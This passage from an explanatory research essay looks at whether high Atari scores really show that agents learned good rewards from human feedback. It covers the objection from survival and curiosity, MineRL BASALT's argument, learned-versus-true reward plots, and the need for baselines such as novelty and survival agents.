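The objection weakens the evidence from some games much more than from others. Suppose an agent with a good reward scores highly 90% of the time. If an agent with a meaningless reward does so 60% of the time, as might be true in Breakout, a high score makes the odds that the reward is good only 1.5 times as high. If the agent with the meaningless reward scores highly only 5% of the time, as might be true in Enduro, a high score makes those odds 18 times as high.

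MineRL BASALT's organisers, who run a competition in which agents learn Minecraft tasks from human feedback, have made a broader version of the argument. They point out that most Atari games have one obvious goal. A Pong or Breakout player who doesn't play to win will lose, so almost any reward that makes an agent act competently will also raise its score. A Minecraft player can build, farm, fight or explore, so an agent that misunderstands the request is unlikely to fulfil it by accident. The competition's tasks, such as making a waterfall, have no score, and people judge the results.

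The point is right about Breakout but overstated for Atari as a whole. Enduro allows at least two goals, since Christiano and colleagues taught one agent to overtake the other cars and another to stay level with them. In Private Eye and Pitfall!, a player can wander for a long time without earning any points.

### Answers to the objection

The most common precaution is to hide the end of the game from the agent, as Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. both did. This rules out a reward for survival alone, but it doesn't address novelty, since the curious agents in Breakout had no end-of-game signal either.

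A goal that differs from the score is a better test of what an agent learns from feedback. In Enduro, an agent learned to keep its car level with its neighbours. Neither curiosity nor survival would produce this behaviour, so the agent must have learned it from the annotators. Researchers can't use the hidden score to evaluate such an agent, but they could if an oracle supplied the unusual goal, for instance by preferring clips in which a Pong agent loses points. An agent that only sought long rallies would fail that test.

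Researchers can also examine the learned reward, not just the agent. Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned reward against true reward, and the agreement they found with the oracle's labels is much harder to explain by novelty than a high score is. The same check showed that T-REX's high score was misleading in Q\*bert, where survival alone also earns thousands of points. These plots cover only the situations the agent visited. A new agent trained on the frozen reward reaches other situations, and three of the 2018 rewards failed this harder test.

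The simplest way to check what human feedback adds is to train a baseline without it. D-REX's survival agents are one example. Ibarz and colleagues tested their agents against pure imitation, which shows what the human comparisons added to the recordings but not what an agent rewarded for novelty would have scored. Huang and colleagues included a novelty baseline, but it also received the game's own reward. GUIDE tested a learner without ratings, and without that baseline the ratings would have looked effective in its modified version of Bowling.

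The baselines a game needs depend on what earns points in it. An experiment on Breakout needs both a survival agent and a curious one. In Montezuma's Revenge, staying alive earns no points, but a curious agent has scored up to 6,700 in a single game, more than twice the average that Ibarz and colleagues' agent reached with recordings and 6,800 comparisons. In Pitfall!, PPO with a novelty bonus averaged −3 even with the true score, so a clearly positive score from a learned reward would be hard to attribute to curiosity.
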